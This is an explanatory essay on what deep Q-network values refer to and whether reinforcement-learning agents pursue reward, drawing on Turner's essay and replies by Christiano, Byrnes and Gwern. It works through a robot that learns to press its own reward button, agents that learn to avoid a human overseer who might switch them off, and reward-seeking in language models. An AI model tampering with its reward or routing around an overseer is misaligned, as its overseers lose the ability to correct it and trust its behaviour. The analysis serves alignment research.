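The sceptic proposes that a value refers to the fixed point, the set of values that the expected update leaves unchanged. In the proposal's favour, one can calculate the fixed point exactly from the features, the data and the discount, and it is a better predictor than the true return of where training will end. The proposal also allows for errors, since a value that hasn't converged yet differs from its fixed point.

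But the fixed point may not exist or may not be unique. In the one-state task with a single weight, the equation had no solution for one reward and two for the other, so the values would refer to nothing in the first case and to two incompatible things in the second. What the values refer to also changes with the mix of data, which changes constantly while an agent is learning, so the same output from the same network for the same screen could mean something different a million frames later.

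The fixed-point account also differs from premise 4 on what values refer to in the zero-reward chain. The training equation there has one solution, a weight of 0, but training drives the weight away from it. If a value refers to what its training makes it match, these values refer to nothing, whereas if it refers to the fixed point, they are incorrect estimates of the true return, which is 0.

### A question that later experience could answer

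Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, describe a robot that learns many predictions in parallel from its sensor readings. They treat a value function as a question, "What will the cumulative future reward be?", and the learned approximation as an answer, which is accurate to the extent that it matches the reward that would actually follow. They acknowledge that the exact error can rarely be measured in practice, but accuracy is still well defined.

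The policy, the reward, the rule for when the prediction ends and the reward on ending specify the question. The features, the policy that gathers the data and how far back the method assigns credit affect only the answer. Almost all of the sceptic's evidence concerns this second group. In the two-state example, the shared weight and the 90% share of data from A are part of the method for answering the question. The correct answers are still 0.9 and 1, and 0.526 is a poor answer.

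The framework does not settle what DQN's values refer to, because Sutton and colleagues let one learner's question be about another learner's estimates. For example, one learner might predict whether the robot is near an obstacle, and a second might predict what the first will estimate once the robot reaches the end of a wall. The sceptic can describe a deep Q-network in the same way, as making a prediction that ends after one step with a final reward equal to $\gamma$ times the frozen target network's highest value. That question is well defined, a single transition yields a sample of its answer, and the network's regression estimates that answer between two refreshes of the target network.

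So the same training is consistent with reading the network's values as predictions about one step or about the whole future. The second reading has more support because the target network is a stand-in for the return, and the algorithm replaces it at each refresh with a network meant to be closer to the return. This argument again relies on what the procedure is for.

Even the long question changes during learning if the agent chooses its own actions. For learners that control the robot, Sutton and colleagues define the question using the greedy policy for the learner's current estimates. The question therefore changes whenever an update to the estimates changes which action looks best, and because of policy churn, this happens in some states at nearly every update. Defining the question by the best possible policy keeps it fixed, but the answer may then be a return the agent could never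 collect, like the reward of 2 in the four-state example of delusional bias.

### Scores for choosing actions

On a deflationary view, Q-values are scores with no further meaning, so there is no question of what they forecast. A greedy agent only needs to know which action has the highest value, so any numbers in the same order would lead it to the same choices. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, and on the deflationary view Q-values have only the imperative kind. The best evidence for this view is the Atari agents with values around 1,000.

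A similar debate exists about models of animal behaviour. Critics of the idea that brains represent value favour policy-gradient models, which adjust action probabilities directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these models still need value for learning, even if not for acting. A policy-gradient agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, and that return is a one-sample estimate of the action's value. Using the immediate reward instead generally leads to a worse policy, except in tasks where a choice doesn't affect later rewards. They argue that the need for value comes from the objective of maximising long-run reward, not from a particular algorithm.

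The objection is more direct for a deep Q-network, because its targets are computed from its own values, so the size of those values matters. Suppose the corridor agent has learned $Q^*$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, and someone adds 1 to both values in cell 3. Their order is unchanged, so on the deflationary view this should make no difference. The next update for stepping right from cell 2 sets that value to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An update for stepping right from cell 3 then restores the correct 1, and an update for stepping left from cell 3 sets that value to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The agent in cell 3 now turns back from the goal. Further replay corrects the values, but the error could not have occurred if only their order mattered. The deflationary view fits a network that has stopped learning much better than one that is still training.

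### Reward as evidence

All these accounts assume that if a value is about reward, it is about the reward signal. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates the signal from what values are about in humans and other animals. Reward signals have to be simple enough to come from innate responses to things like food and harm, while an agent's ultimate aim may be far more complex. The paper proposes that the signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. Similarly, in vision, a signal on the retina updates an estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina.

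Formally, a hidden parameter fixes the basic value of each transition, and the reward is a noisy observation of that value. Ordinary tabular TD learning still converges to the right long-run values if the observations are correct on average. It fails if they are systematically biased, as when the agent values healthy eating but the reward responds to sugar. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward is itself what the agent values.

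Because Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards, the accuracy of the network's values depends on what they are about. A network that predicts a tally of scoring events can be exactly right if its values are about the clipped reward, but if they are about the game score, clipping makes the signal systematically misleading. Nothing in the network determines which of the two they are about. It doesn't estimate any quantity behind the reward, so de Font-Reaulx's account of minds applies to it only through its designers' intentions.

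De Font-Reaulx points out that someone could organise their life around holiness, and that this would explain what they do even if holiness doesn't exist. A representation can therefore be about something that nothing in the world matches, so the sceptic can't use premise 3 alone to show that values aren't about reward.

### Reward shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise rarely find the real one. Ng, Harada and Russell identified in 1999 a form of this, potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$

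$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that starts in $s_0$, the discounted extra rewards are $-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, then $-\gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on. They sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ because all the other terms cancel. The return from any state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does, so the new optimal values are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and the actions in each state rank in the same order as before.

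In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, let the potential of each cell be the optimal value of its best action: 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

| Cell and action | Plain reward | Plain $Q^*$ | Shaped reward | Shaped $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0.73 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, left | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
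| 3, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With shaped reward, the agent still walks straight to the goal, but it assigns the winning step a value of 0. This value predicts the shaped reward exactly but does not reflect the point the agent is about to score. An agent that ignored everything after the next step would learn the same values.

Shaping can also remove the inaccuracy that premise 3 relies on. If the designer of the two-state example gives A and B potentials of 0.9 and 1, both shaped rewards are 0, and the single shared weight settles at 0, which is exactly right for both states with any mix of data. The designer must already know the true values to choose those potentials, but the example shows that whether a network's values equal a return depends partly on how the designer specifies the reward.

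Shaping also counts against the deflationary view. Suppose one tabular agent learns from shaped rewards with all its values starting at 0, and another learns from plain rewards with the values in each state starting at $\Phi(s)$. If both have the same experiences, substituting one agent's values into the other's update shows that they make identical TD errors at every step. Their values always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so they prefer the same actions. The deflationist would say there is nothing to tell them apart. In Sutton and colleagues' framework, their values answer different questions, because the reward is part of the question. Only the second description explains why the plain-reward agent's values predict its points and the other agent's don't.

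### A frozen network and a changed reward

Suppose the corridor agent has learned $Q^*$, and its designers stop its training and move the reward of 1 from the right-hand exit to the left-hand one. The agent keeps walking right, because its learned values still predict a return of up to 1 there, and receives 0. If training had continued, two sweeps would have replaced all six entries with the new optimal values.

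Butlin argues that a system whose learning has stopped is still an agent, because its outputs still result from a learning process of the right kind. That process also determines what its values are for, but it leaves two possibilities open because there was only one reward during training. If the values' function is to predict the training reward, they remain correct, since walking right would still earn that reward if it were in place. If their function is to predict whatever the current reward is, they became wrong when the designers moved it.

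For Sutton and colleagues there is no ambiguity, because changing the reward changes the question. The frozen values are correct for the old question and wrong for the new one. On de Font-Reaulx's view, whether the values are right depends on why the reward changed. If the designers were correcting a mistake, the new signal is better evidence and the values were wrong all along. If a fault changed the reward, the old signal was better evidence and the values are still right.

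### Where the verdicts agree and differ

The zero-reward chain and the two-state example involve no choice of action, so the deflationary view does not apply to either. The table lists the verdicts, with "function" meaning the function of forecasting reward.

| Account | Values growing without reward | 0.526 for returns of 0.9 and 1 | Shaped corridor | Frozen agent, reward moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
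| Correlation | No subject, because the return never varies | No subject, because the value never varies | Follows shaped reward, not points | Followed returns in training, but not now |
| Function | Wrong | Wrong | Right about shaped reward | Depends on whether the function is tied to the old reward |
| Fixed point | Wrong | Right | Right | Right for the old training equation |
| Answer to a question | Wrong | Wrong | Right answer to a changed question | Right for the old question, wrong for the new |
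| Scores only | Nothing to assess | Nothing to assess | Same as without shaping | Now choose badly |
| Evidence | Wrong | Wrong | Too low by the potential, if points are the object | Depends on which reward is better evidence |

No account, including the fixed-point account, treats the growing values as correct, so the most dramatic failure of bootstrapping gives the sceptic no special support. The accounts that assign a forecast also agree when the values are stored in a table that has converged on unshaped, unchanged rewards, because $Q^*$, the fixed point and the greedy policy's return are then equal.

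The sceptic's conclusion depends on how the value of 0.526 is interpreted. The value is correct only under the fixed-point account, so the sceptic needs that account. Under every other account, it is either a bad estimate of reward or not an estimate at all. Because fixed points can be missing, multiple or dependent on what is in the replay buffer, the functional account and Sutton and colleagues' account explain more, including why researchers can measure overestimation and why reducing it tends to help. But under both accounts, what the values refer to depends partly on the designers' purposes, so neither refutes a sceptic who insists that reference must come from the training updates alone.

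Accounts that agree about 0.526 can disagree about shaping and freezing, because both change which reward is at issue without changing what the agent prefers to do. Anyone who measures a network's errors must first decide what its values refer to. Nagarajan and colleagues used clipped rewards and nearly greedy agents. Double DQN's predictions would have had different errors if they had been compared with raw scores or a perfect player's returns.

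## Does an agent that acts on these values pursue reward?

People commonly describe a deep Q-network as an agent that tries to maximise reward. The description combines three claims:

- Training selects for reward, so it tends to produce agents that collect a lot of it.
- The agent picks the action with the highest learned value.
- The agent aims at reward itself and would give up other outcomes to get it.

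A greedy Q-agent picks the highest-valued action by definition, but people disagree about whether that means it aims at reward. Most of the debate took place on online forums about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it responds to the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022).

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition concerns choices, so such an agent need not represent reward internally. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Turner argues that each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are about trash. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reinforcement, but its training has not made it act to get the button pressed.

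De Font-Reaulx distinguishes two roles that theories require reward to play: supplying update signals and being what the agent tries to achieve. Turner thinks reward supplies update signals, but that nobody should assume the agent also tries to achieve it.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. He later explained that only the essay's analysis was limited to these methods and that he thought its lesson applied more generally. A deep Q-network also has no model of its environment, but it chooses actions by comparing estimates of future reward, which makes it a harder case for his argument.

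### What training selects for

A policy-gradient update changes the weights in a direction that, on average, raises the agent's return. In a comment under the essay, Turner points out that DQN updates don't have this property. DQN's loss changes with the data the agent's own policy collects, and the agent learns nothing from experiences it hasn't had.

DQN therefore selects for reward only indirectly. Each training step makes the values more consistent with their targets, which usually improves play. But in the four-state example of delusional bias, the weights with the best policy had the larger Bellman error. Researchers select for reward more directly when they tune settings by score and keep the best policy from a run.

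### A button within reach

Suppose the trash robot now learns by Q-learning and can press the button itself. If it bins one piece of trash every ten steps, for a reward of 1 each, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value of continuing to clean is about 9.6. Each press also gives a reward of 1, and the robot can press on every step.

The robot presses the button once by accident. The target for that action is $1 + 0.99 \times 9.6$, or about 10.5, because the robot could go back to cleaning afterwards. Once replay has moved the estimate to 10.5, pressing has a higher estimated value than cleaning. The robot presses again, and the estimate climbs toward 100. By Turner's definition, this robot now chooses reward over the task.

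The result required only exploration and accurate learning. Turner anticipates this case and advises designers to keep the button away from an AI until it can model how pressing the button would affect it. That advice depends on the AI then declining to press the button, and a plain Q-agent has no model of that effect.

If the designers freeze the network and disconnect the button, the robot keeps pressing it, just as the frozen corridor agent kept walking to the old exit. An Atari network doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it can pursue only the kinds of situation that used to precede reward.

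### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the essay's comments that a policy that chooses whatever will bring reward tends to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to select the first. The two policies can coincide only if the reward signal matches the task perfectly, which he considers an extremely strong condition. He also rejects Turner's comparison with people, who don't single-mindedly pursue their own reward signals, because human brains do much besides reinforcement learning.

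Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that an agent sees a limited set of examples, and if reward and task completion go together in the early ones, it may come to favour either. A capable agent that favours the task may then avoid the experiences that would teach it to favour reward. Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration can leave an agent with goals other than reward even if it doesn't deliberately avoid anything. Lukas Finnveden thought this less likely when reward always deviates slightly from the task. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like.

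For a Q-agent, Christiano's argument is strongest where the data are good. If putting trash behind the sofa earns the same reward as putting it in the bin, and the robot tries both, a table of Q-values will value both correctly and the robot will choose the quicker one. Only reward corrects the values, so they can't retain a preference for real cleanliness. Where the robot hasn't tried an action, the values rest on initial guesses or generalisation, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect them to track reward.

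### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner describes an agent that has so far earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner argues that training need not lead the agent to the blueberry. It may never explore that far, or it may stay out of the maze because it foresees that eating the blueberry would change its values and lead it to collect fewer raspberries in future.

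The exploration argument applies to an ordinary Q-agent. Suppose the maze is a line of five junctions. At junction 1 the agent can take the raspberry, which ends the episode, or move on. At each later junction it can go back or move on, and moving on from junction 5 reaches the blueberry. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and initial values of 0, the agent soon learns to head for the raspberry from every junction. If it takes a random action on 10% of steps, it then moves on at each junction with 5% probability and reaches the blueberry about once in 2.6 million episodes.

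With a table and enough replay, finding the blueberry raises the value of moving on from junction 1 to $0.9^4 \times 100$, or about 66, and the agent goes for the blueberry from then on. It has no way to keep its earlier preference for raspberries. But if the designers clip rewards to 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, the agent keeps choosing the raspberry even after finding the blueberry, because both fruits then give a reward of 1 and the raspberry is nearer.

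The argument from foresight assumes that the agent can predict its own learning. Jacob Cannell, a commenter, called this a bizarre combination because an agent able to predict how a reward would change it should also be able to predict the reward, and would seek it. He offered to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry, but neither he nor Turner ran the experiment. Turner replied that people noticed how vices reinforce themselves long before they knew of reward circuits in the brain, and that an agent could avoid the blueberry as people avoid a vice.

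The answer depends on how the planner scores its plans. Algorithms like EfficientZero add up the rewards they predict along a plan and then add a learned value for the state where the plan stops:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\,\hat r_k + \gamma^n\,\hat V(s_n)$$

This has the same form as an $n$-step return, with predicted rewards $\hat r_k$ in place of observed ones. Suppose the planner's values $\hat V$ were learned while it was training with raspberries, but its model correctly predicts the blueberry's reward.

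| Agent | Taking the raspberry | Best plan that moves on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner that has never reached the blueberry | 1 | 0.81 | Raspberry |
| Q-learner that has, after enough replay | 1 | 66 | Blueberry |
| The same, with rewards clipped to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | Raspberry |
| Planner that looks 3 steps ahead | 1 | 0.81 | Raspberry |
| Planner that looks 5 steps ahead | 1 | 66 | Blueberry |

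Where the figure is 0.81, the best plan that moves on is to turn straight back for the raspberry. Cannell is right about a planner that searches far enough to reach the blueberry and counts predicted reward in its score. A planner with a shorter search behaves as Turner says, although it isn't protecting its values. A planner would deliberately avoid the blueberry only if it scored the blueberry by its current liking for raspberries and left out the predicted 100.

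### Does a planner optimise reward or its learned values?

Byrnes argues more generally that an agent that imagines possible futures usually can't evaluate them with the real reward function, so it uses a learned value function and plans to achieve a high learned value. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which scores positions with a network except when the game is about to end. He also doubts that anyone could write a reward function that evaluates a half-formed plan, such as an idea for a new kind of microscope, whereas a learned value function could score it. The learned values might approach the real returns in time, but Byrnes doesn't expect this in a changing world with too many actions to try, some of them irreversible.

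Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, takes the opposite view of AlphaZero. He argues that its tree search converges on the true result of the game as it expands, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. He treats the network as a cache, which saves the search some work but doesn't change what it computes. As evidence he cites Go programs that gave up territory when they were ahead to make victory safer. The programs were rewarded only for winning, and search led them away from the usual proxies of captured stones and large margins.

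Turner answers that this would be right if agents chose their actions mainly by searching on the reward itself, as idealised agents do, but that AlphaZero's choices depend heavily on its network. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) complicates both accounts by finding that, in many states, the moves AlphaZero's network proposes conflict with the values it assigns. So a planner's learned part may not contain one consistent objective for the search to pursue or correct.

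A deep Q-network (DQN) searches only by comparing at most 18 numbers, one for each Atari action, and has no further search to correct its estimates. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, groups it with AlphaGo as a system containing a component that looks for actions that maximise "some learned objective". He offers this to explain why researchers in the 2010s, when DQN and AlphaGo were among the most celebrated results, expected future AI to maximise reward. He also warns against inferring "this policy chooses its actions in order to get reward" from "training optimised this policy for reward".

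Gwern claims that reward is the target for most of the methods in Sutton and Barto's textbook. The simplest of these are for bandits, tasks in which the reward for each action arrives immediately and the agent faces the same choice each time. His claim is hard to dispute there, because the learned value is an average of observed rewards, with no bootstrapping. For longer tasks, the claim relies on convergence theorems, which require the agent to try every action in every state. Turner points out in his essay that a person whose learning algorithm met this condition would try every addictive drug, and that no real agent explores so thoroughly.

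The reward an agent pursues depends on the algorithm, even among textbook methods. Gwern notes that Sarsa and Q-learning can differ in whether they learn to get around a human who might switch them off. Suppose an overseer sometimes takes control in one corner of a room and steers the robot away from its goal. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action the overseer forces, so the value of entering that corner falls and the robot learns to avoid it. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action available there, even if the overseer would override it, so the value of entering the corner doesn't fall and the robot pursues the reward it would get if nobody interfered.

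### When the learned values are wrong

We can't tell how well a greedy agent pursues reward just from how far its learned values are from the returns. Some Atari agents played reasonably well with impossibly large values, while a bias of 0.2 in every maximum made the corridor agent turn back from the goal.

It is tempting to say that such an agent has a different goal, and there is a precise sense in which it always does. For any table of values, define an implied reward

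$$\tilde r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, the table then holds exactly the optimal action values of a task with the implied reward $\tilde r$, which equals the real reward minus the average TD error. In the biased corridor, $\tilde r$ is 0.18 higher than the real reward on every step that doesn't end the episode, so the agent that paces back and forth is acting optimally for a task that rewards it for staying.

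Because this works for any numbers, including random ones, it can't show that an agent has a goal. Most of the failures in earlier sections are better explained as errors. The corridor agent's bias comes from noise and fades as the noise averages out. The agent with no experience of stepping left from cell 2 needs one such step to correct its values. The passive networks of Ostrovski and colleagues got worse at their games, and nothing in their behaviour suggested that they had become good at something else. *Hallucinating Value* describes a similar fault in agents that also learn from simulated experience. If the simulator produces states that don't exist, and the agent updates the values of real states toward the values of those states, its action values become misleading and it plays worse.

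Mehta and Meyn's example comes closest to a stable alternative goal. In about half of their training runs, the agent settled on the optimal values for a different set of costs, and further training did not change them. But the researchers supplied those values as a feature, in a task with two states, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible.

Showing the same thing in a large network would take several kinds of evidence. The agent would have to pursue the other outcome competently, from unfamiliar starting points and by new routes. A single description of that outcome would have to predict the agent's choices in situations that were not used to write the description. The behaviour would also have to persist through further training that included the better alternatives, because an error that a little more data removes is hard to call a goal.

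Turner's essay points out that if the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. To test for this, researchers could train a Q-network in a maze where the rewarded exit is always a red door on the right, then freeze the network and put a red door on the left, a plain door on the right and the reward somewhere else. If the network heads for the red door from every starting point, its values track red doors. If it goes right, its values track a direction, and if it wanders, they have failed to generalise. A low TD error in training is compatible with all three outcomes. The Atari studies of overestimation and divergence don't distinguish them either, because they measured scores and value errors.

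Such a test can't show that a frozen network aims at reward itself, because the network can't find out where the reward has gone. To find out, an agent needs information about reward as it acts. Gwern describes a network that chooses between two levers and receives its recent rewards as input. Because the winning lever sometimes changed during training, the frozen network switches levers after a few failures. An ordinary feedforward network without that input would keep pulling the old lever. The network that switches comes closer to aiming at reward, although it may have learned only when to change levers.

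Turner has since set a demanding standard for saying that a system aims at reward. In more than 70% of clear choices, across varied tasks, the system would have to choose a higher reward signal over finishing the task. It would have to do this after ordinary training without instructions to maximise reward, and it would also have to try to influence the signal. The button-pressing robot meets much of this standard in its one task, but the evidence about bootstrapping doesn't show whether any agent would meet it in general.

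### Where language models fit

Chan wrote in 2024 that practically everyone applying reinforcement learning to the leading language models used variants of policy gradients, and as far as developers have disclosed, that is still the usual approach in 2026. These models don't act on Q-values. They sample each next word from probabilities that training has adjusted, so even the claim that the agent picks the action with the highest learned value is not guaranteed by construction.

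Learned values can still affect training, because many policy-gradient methods also train a value network and use it to estimate each step's advantage, which is how much better the step turned out than expected. They then strengthen or weaken each step of an answer according to its advantage. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes reward in these methods as controlling the strength of updates.

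Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with no discount. The value network estimates a 20% chance of success before some step and 90% after it, but the answer turns out to be wrong. If the method uses the final reward, the step's advantage is $0 - 0.2 = -0.2$, and training discourages the step. If the method bootstraps from the next estimate, the advantage is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and training encourages the step even though it contributed to a wrong answer. When the value network is only a baseline subtracted from the observed return, its errors add noise but don't change the average direction of the update. Some methods drop the value network and compare several answers to the same question.

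Errors from bootstrapping can therefore shape which habits a language model acquires, but the finished model doesn't use the value network, and whether it aims at reward depends mostly on other things. Gwern argues that a policy-gradient method can train a network that itself plans to obtain reward, as the lever example suggests. Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely in language models than he did in 2022, partly because these models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the start. He still expects that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.
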